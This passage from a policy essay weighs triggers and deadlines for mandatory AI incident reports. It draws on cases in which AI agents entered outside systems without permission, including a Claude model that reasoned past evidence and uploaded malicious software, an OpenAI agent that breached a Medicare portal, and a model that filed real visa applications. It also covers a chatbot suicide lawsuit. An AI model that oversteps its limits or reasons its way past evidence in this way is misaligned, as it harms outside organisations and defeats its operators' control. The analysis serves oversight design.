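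By September Anthropic had tested that belief. Researchers re-ran the models from points in the original transcripts and altered the evidence they saw. They focused mainly on Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, where 15 real systems installed it. Clearer evidence that the setting was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now concluded that the incidents involved recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in ways that justify carrying on. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

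| | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Main explanation | Mistaken set-up and a false belief | Biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the mistaken set-up |
| Mythos 5 | Believed it was in a simulation | Disregarded strong evidence that it was not |
| The research model that stopped by itself | A possible sign that newer models behave better | Possibly luck, since it carried on in most re-runs |
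| Number of incidents | Three | Four |

The revision did not change the basic facts of the first three incidents. In both accounts, models had entered real systems at the same organisations without permission. A July report limited to those facts would have been accurate and would have needed little correction in September. If the report had also had to name the cause, it would have been wrong, or at least too favourable to the model, even though Anthropic appears to have written its first account in good faith and in a hurry to publish.

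The revision could also affect whether an incident is reportable. A firm that blames a set-up error has little reason to ask whether its model has shown increased catastrophic risk, but it has more reason if it later finds that the model was reckless. Anthropic still reports no attempt by Claude to hide evidence or evade oversight, so the deception category probably doesn't apply under either explanation. But a firm could decide in July that it had nothing to report and reach the opposite conclusion in September without any new event. Under a determination trigger, its reporting clock would start in September.

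The September account may not be the last. Anthropic had not yet studied the January incident in the same depth, and it had signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks for an independent investigation.

### The dated cases together

The deadlines below run from the day the developer connected its own model to the incident. They are meant to test the rules, and a company that missed one did not necessarily break the law. The New York and Illinois duties had not yet taken effect. California's had, but Cal OES judged the Hugging Face case to be below its threshold, and Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the Anthropic incidents or the German one either. The EU's duties may not apply because they mainly concern systems on the market, and several of these models were unreleased.

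| Case | Event | Developer makes the connection | 72 hours | 15 days | Affected party told | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 15 August | 27 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | 27 July | 8 August | Notice sent 27 July | At least 88 days |
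| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | August | August or September | By September | Over 6 months |

Based on these dates, most or all of the delay in every case came before the developer knew its model was involved. The 12-day difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day window is small compared with the detection lag in every case except Hugging Face. A strict deadline after discovery would clearly have led to earlier notice only in the Medicare case, where it would have come two to four weeks sooner.

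### When everyone agrees except on the cause

In some incidents, the date, victim and product are known, and only the cause is disputed. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in April 2025 sued the company in a San Francisco court that August. They allege in their complaint that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that nobody had stepped in.

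In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that the boy had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him towards help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting round its safeguards.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight other state attorneys general followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. Because these suits are partly about what the company told the public, a court could decide much of them without ruling on what caused any particular death.

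Both sides in the Raine case can draw on the same conversations, because a chatbot might suggest a helpline many times and still make matters worse in other messages. The logs show what ChatGPT and the boy wrote to each other, but not what he would have done without it. Doctors can sometimes test a suspected drug reaction by stopping the drug, but no similar test is possible here.

Statistics from many users would be more helpful for judging whether a chatbot raises the risk of suicide than for judging whether it contributed to a particular death. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 10 million users in a group where 10 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. About 1,000 users would die by suicide in a year if the chatbot had no effect, and about 1,050 if it raised the risk by 5%. The extra 50 deaths would be a serious public harm, but on these figures alone, the chance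 that any one death was among them would be less than 5%. Evidence about the individual could raise or lower that chance a great deal, but would rarely make the chatbot's role certain.

A court can still reach a verdict, because civil cases are decided on what is more likely than not. But that may take years, the parties may settle first, and a finding about one user is little evidence about the next. If reporting were required only once the cause was established, it would be subject to the same delays and limits.

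In the Raine case, the reporting deadline would have depended on what triggers the duty to report. If OpenAI first learned of the death from the lawsuit, filed on 26 August 2025, a rule like NHTSA's, under which an allegation is enough, would have required a report by 31 August. The EU's rule for deaths, which requires only a suspected causal link, would have required one by 5 September at the latest if it had applied to a general-purpose chatbot. A determination trigger would have set no deadline, since OpenAI argued in court that its product was not the cause.

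## Which trigger suits AI incidents

A good reporting trigger brings the report in early and produces few needless reports. It also leaves the firm little room to move the date, gives a regulator a starting point it can prove, and takes little time from the people handling the incident. No trigger does best on all five tests, and the ranking changes with the kind of incident. For example, a developer may be able to learn from its logs within hours what its agent did to someone else's network, but it cannot determine from any log whether a chatbot caused a suicide.

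### Intrusions and loss of control

The table applies the five tests to an AI agent that breaks into an outside system or escapes its developer's limits.

| Trigger | Speed | Needless reports | Room to move the date | Proof of the date | Burden during the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Deadline may pass before anyone knows | Few | None | Easy if logs survive | Overdue before the response begins |
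| Discovery | Fast | Some | Some, by not looking | Usually a dated alert or message | High in the first hours |
| Suspicion | Fast | Very many, if automated flags count | Some, by monitoring less | A dated alert | High, because most alerts lead nowhere |
| Reasonable belief | Usually a few days slower | Few | Some, by checking slowly | Open to argument, but logs help | Low if the notice is short |
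| Determination | Slow, or never | Fewest | Most | Easy only if the firm recorded a decision | Lowest |

Anthropic's search of its old test runs shows why suspicion is a poor trigger for reporting AI incidents. If each of the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in its first pass had counted as a suspicion, the company would have had to file about 2.3 million reports for each of the four real incidents. Waiting for a reasonable belief removes nearly all of these reports and need not take long. OpenAI went from noticing odd behaviour to identifying a probable link with Hugging Face in a day. Waiting for a determination takes much longer. Three weeks later, OpenAI still had no legal classification.

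The result also depends on what the firm must believe. In Illinois it must have grounds to believe that a *critical safety incident* has occurred, which means weighing injury, deception or catastrophic risk. If the law asked only whether a model had entered someone else's system without permission, the firm would have grounds for belief much sooner from the same logs. Arnold and Llerena make this argument about the state laws generally. They argue that nobody can tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk without the information the reports are supposed to supply. They would let deception or loss of control trigger a report but would not require either one.

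Loss of control is harder to put on a list than a break-in. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a definition that three US agencies offered in voluntary guidance in October 2026. Under that definition, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. One of Anthropic's models seems to have done this when it was told to fill in a practice version of a US government form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The model didn't hack anything or hurt anyone, so a list limited to break-ins would miss the case.

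The guidance excludes actions directed mainly by an attacker, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. This exclusion makes sense for studying how models misbehave, but it would be a mistake in a reporting trigger, because the developer would have to rule out an attacker before it knew whether to report. The authority would want to hear about the incident whether or not an attacker directed it.

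### Model theft

A developer may never be certain that someone has copied its weights. The first sign might be an unexplained transfer of data from the server that holds them, and if the intruder deleted the logs, the investigation might find nothing more. Under a determination trigger, the developer would then not have to report the suspected theft.

Requiring reports on suspicion works better here than it does for intrusions, because there are far fewer false alarms. Suppose ten developers each have five unexplained transfers a year. The authority would receive 50 reports, about one a week, and could read them all even if 49 turned out to be backups or engineers' mistakes. Late reporting also does more damage, since nobody can recall a stolen copy and the same thieves may already be inside another developer's network.

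Lawmakers can get most of this benefit without a separate trigger for theft if they list unauthorised access to the storage that holds the weights, rather than proven copying. The developer would then reasonably believe that a listed event had occurred once it confirmed the intrusion. Similarly, a company that loses an unencrypted USB key must report the loss even if it doesn't know whether anyone read the files. The regulator would also have a better chance of proving the date, because a cloud host may hold its own access records.

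The report should be confidential, at least at first. Investigators may be trying to trace an intruder, and a public announcement would reveal that the intrusion has been noticed.

### Harm to users when the cause is disputed

An event trigger is nearly useless for suicides among chatbot users. In the earlier hypothetical example, the company would have to file about 1,000 reports a year even if its chatbot had no effect, and it would never learn of most of the deaths. A determination trigger produces too few reports, because a company that denies causing a death has nothing to report.

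Drug safety rules avoid both problems by relying on someone else's suspicion. For AI, a report could be due once a relative, doctor, coroner or court filing links a death or serious injury to the product, and the company's records show that the person used it. The company can't delay the allegation by investigating slowly, and a letter or court stamp proves when it was made. Some allegations will be wrong, but checking whether an account exists takes much less work than deciding what caused a death.

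There is also less need to hurry. Arnold and Llerena accept relaxed deadlines for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that companies can concentrate on limiting the damage. This reasoning is more persuasive for a disputed death than for an intrusion, where the victim may still be exposed. By Information Age's dates, Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its Medicare portal 88 days after OpenAI's agent had used it. Arnold and Llerena also suggest that where quick reporting would interfere with the response, the law could require a simple notice first and the full report after the event is over.

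### What reformers have proposed

The companies subject to these laws have a similar complaint about having to identify causes. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that deadlines which assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce unreliable reports or put unrealistic burdens on companies. The Forum concludes that deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis, but its warning is an equally good reason to require a first notice that contains no analysis.

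*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine safety-critical industries in the United States and suggests that a phased reporting duty may suit high-severity AI incidents, with a first report shortly after discovery and amendments as the investigation goes on. The first report lets officials judge whether they need to respond. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill in Congress takes a similar approach. His office says developers would file initial reports and then supplement them, and that the bill encourages companies to file in good faith before they have complete information.

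The detailed causal categories in the OECD's proposed format would fit better in a final report.

Disagreement is much greater over which events to include, especially near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. The Forum wants to leave near misses to voluntary sharing, because too many reports would hide the serious ones. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published in September 2026, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the existing approach, arguing that rules should respond to demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical harms.

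Experience with voluntary schemes is mixed. American aviation staff have sent more than two million reports to a confidential system run by NASA, according to Wei and Heim, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined a similar system for US railways. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would follow aviation's example, because AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The summer's break-ins also weaken the case for a narrow law. They were demonstrated events, yet *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met the state definitions.

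Two broader studies put more weight on what the state learns than on the exact trigger. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and treats how that information is sorted as one of the choices that will shape the system for years. Both aims favour early notice, because an authority can sort only the incidents it knows about.

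### OpenAI's request and Australia's plans

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor those models for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days earlier.

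OpenAI's wording would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and probably the Medicare one, because the agent in that case got past access controls and retrieved non-public data. It would not cover the visa applications, where the model used a public form. As The Next Web describes it, the request was about which models and conduct the law should cover, so it would not settle what "discovering" an incident means. The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act on it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, also said it was a mistake that the law did not cover the hack.

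Nathan Calvin of Encode AI welcomed the request, though he found it "a little funny" that OpenAI spoke of supporting a law it had not backed until the governor signed it. Others suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said monitoring duties could protect large developers by raising costs for smaller rivals, but that the protections might still be needed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

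Australia has more freedom to choose a trigger because it has no AI reporting law to amend. The Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies, and it strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its investigation. OpenAI waited even though no determination trigger applied to it, which suggests that companies finish investigating first by default and that a law would have to require early notice to change this.

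### A combined rule

The strongest design takes a different part from each of the older systems: the list of events from aviation, reasonable belief from cybersecurity, the outsider's allegation from drug safety, and a limit on the inquiry from product safety. A clause might read:

> A developer must notify the Office within 72 hours of learning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that its AI system was involved in a listed event, whatever the cause. Within 30 days after that deadline, it must file a full report or explain why the event does not qualify. It may not withhold the report because the cause is unsettled or disputed. It must monitor its systems for listed events, keep the records for two years, and correct its notices as it learns more. A notice given in good faith is not an admission of fault and carries no penalty if it proves mistaken.

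The list would have four entries: a model's unauthorised access to an outside system; unauthorised access to a model's weights; an agent's significant breach of the limits its operator set; and a death or serious injury that an outsider has linked to the product in one of the ways described above. "Involved" would mean that the system had acted on the affected network, exchanged messages with the injured person, or been the target of a theft. A developer should also be treated as having learned whatever its testing contractors learn. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory ran, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

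The list should have few exceptions. Wei and Heim cite a study of American data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Under those laws, companies failed to report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

The firm has 30 days from the date the notice was due to decide whether the event qualifies, so filing the notice late doesn't extend the deadline. Thirty days is usually enough to establish what a model did, though not always why. Anthropic had the basic facts of its first three incidents within days but was still revising its explanation in September. A short limit could also lead a firm to decide wrongly that an event doesn't qualify. That is less dangerous than it was with Boeing's faulty alert, because the authority would already have the notice and could challenge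 the firm's reasons.

### The clause applied to the Medicare intrusion

OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. If that record contained the basic facts, the notice would have been due on 15 August and the full report on 14 September. OpenAI actually sent its first email on 10 September. Under the clause, the authority would have known about the intrusion 26 days sooner, and OpenAI could have kept investigating until four days after the date of that email.

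OpenAI said in its email that a model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, had read parts of some internal files, and had created a small test file. This doesn't explain why the model did it, but Services Australia didn't need to know why to start fixing the server, so the notice could have been very short.

The 54 days before 12 August are harder to shorten, because the 72 hours begin only when the developer learns the facts. For that period, the clause relies on the separate duty to monitor. If OpenAI had reviewed the agent's session within a week, it would have owed a notice by 29 June. A regulator would have to show that a week was a reasonable standard for an agent with internet access and fewer safeguards than a public model. That would be easier than proving what OpenAI "should have known" on a particular day in June, because the regulator could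 ask what monitoring was running and when anyone first opened the log.

Logs matter as much as monitoring. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) notes that the state laws require reports but don't specify what evidence a developer must keep. GovAI wants the law to specify this data, and the October federal guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs. Keeping logs for two years would comfortably cover the longest detection lag among the dated cases, which was over six months.

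OpenAI says its new safeguards have required "substantial engineering work", so Kimura's worry about smaller firms is fair. A law could require every developer to keep logs, which is fairly cheap, and require active monitoring only for agents that can reach outside systems or for developers above a certain size. The drawback is that some small developers would have evidence of an incident without knowing it, though a victim who came forward could ask them to search for it.

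### Too many notices for a small office

Under the clause, a developer would report some events that turn out to be trivial, and a state office with a few staff could quickly fall behind. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report doesn't give an agency the capacity to respond, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* lists government resourcing among the things a reporting system needs.

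Most of the danger of over-reporting comes from near misses. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. If AI were similar, an office that received 10 reports of harm a year might also receive up to 3,000 reports of near misses. The clause therefore leaves near misses off the list, and they belong in periodic totals instead.

The office also needs a way to tell urgent notices from routine ones. American banks report so defensively that their reports of the worst cases look much like the rest, and an AI developer afraid of a penalty might do the same. The form could ask the developer how likely the event is to be real, how serious it would be if so, and whether anyone is still exposed. Officials could then read a notice of a confirmed intrusion into a hospital before one about an unexplained file transfer. Some developers would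 play down every incident, but the full report, due within weeks, would show whose first estimates were unreliable.

Someone will need the power to change the list as experience accumulates. New York gives its regulators rulemaking authority, while California relies on recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A regulator that could drop a useless category within months would have less reason to start with too short a list.

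### The clause applied to a disputed death

In the Raine case, the parents' lawsuit of 26 August 2025 linked their son's death to ChatGPT and described his conversations with it. If OpenAI hadn't heard of the death before, its notice would have been due on 29 August and its full report on 28 September. The report would have given the dates of use, the number of messages OpenAI's systems had flagged, and how the chatbot and the company responded. OpenAI could have denied in the same document that ChatGPT had caused the death. The authority would have had a record of the facts without either side conceding anything.

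Companies will still worry that a court will treat the report as a confession. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. This worry can discourage reporting and record-keeping. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from legal discovery. Wei and Heim also warn that firms expecting lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records.

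The words "not an admission of fault" solve only part of this, because a plaintiff could still use the report to find evidence. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, Moran's bill would go further by protecting reports from public disclosure and keeping them from counting as a waiver of legal rights, while the Commerce Department could still use them to enforce the law. Lawmakers could also bar the use of the initial notice to prove fault in a civil case.

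Safe harbours should cover only liability that arises from taking part in reporting. IAPS proposes protection of this kind, and GovAI wants to test similar arrangements for early and candid reports. If a safe harbour also covered the underlying harm, a company could avoid compensating a family by filing a report. The conversations must also stay available to the courts, or parents would lose their best evidence because the company had reported it. A report that leaves out the worst part of an incident, as Cruise's did, should not qualify for good-faith protection.

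A mistaken report could also damage a company's reputation. If the office keeps initial notices confidential, the company can withdraw a false alarm without being publicly named. But an incident may still become public, because the developer or the office has to warn the victim of an intrusion, who may disclose it. A developer with listed shares may also have to tell investors about a serious incident. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, so this will soon be a practical question.

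These protections make it harder to hold companies to account, and Wei and Heim found that few systems manage to pursue both learning and accountability. A company that expects a fine will say less. To limit this conflict, the clause penalises silence, missing logs and dishonest reports, and leaves other law to decide who pays for the harm. But a developer that has behaved recklessly will still have reasons to say as little as possible.

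### Periodic totals

Individual reports are a poor way to find out whether a chatbot worsens its users' mental health. Suppose a developer files figures every quarter. One version of its chatbot has 4 million users and draws 80 complaints of serious psychological harm, or 20 per million. After an update, it has 5 million users and draws 200 such complaints, or 40 per million. Nobody reading one complaint could tell that the rate had doubled. News coverage might explain part of the increase, so the figures wouldn't prove that the update was harmful, but the authority would have good reason to ask what had changed.

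Drug regulators' reports lack the user counts that this calculation needs, but an AI developer usually knows how many people used each version and for how long. The same approach suits biased hiring tools, repeated failures of a safeguard, and near misses such as failed attempts by agents to leave a test environment. It would also suit Arnold and Llerena's combined and anonymised reports.

Reporting totals also avoids the argument about triggers. A quarterly report is due on a fixed date, so the firm can't postpone it by investigating slowly, and the regulator doesn't have to prove when it was due. But a quarterly total doesn't help a hospital that has an intruder in its network today, and a firm could hide a serious event in the total. Any event on the list should therefore also get its own notice.

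Developers can count only the incidents they can see. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* for independent incident reporting, partly because people can run capable models on their own machines. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer would have a log of such an attack, so the first report would have to come from a victim or a security company.
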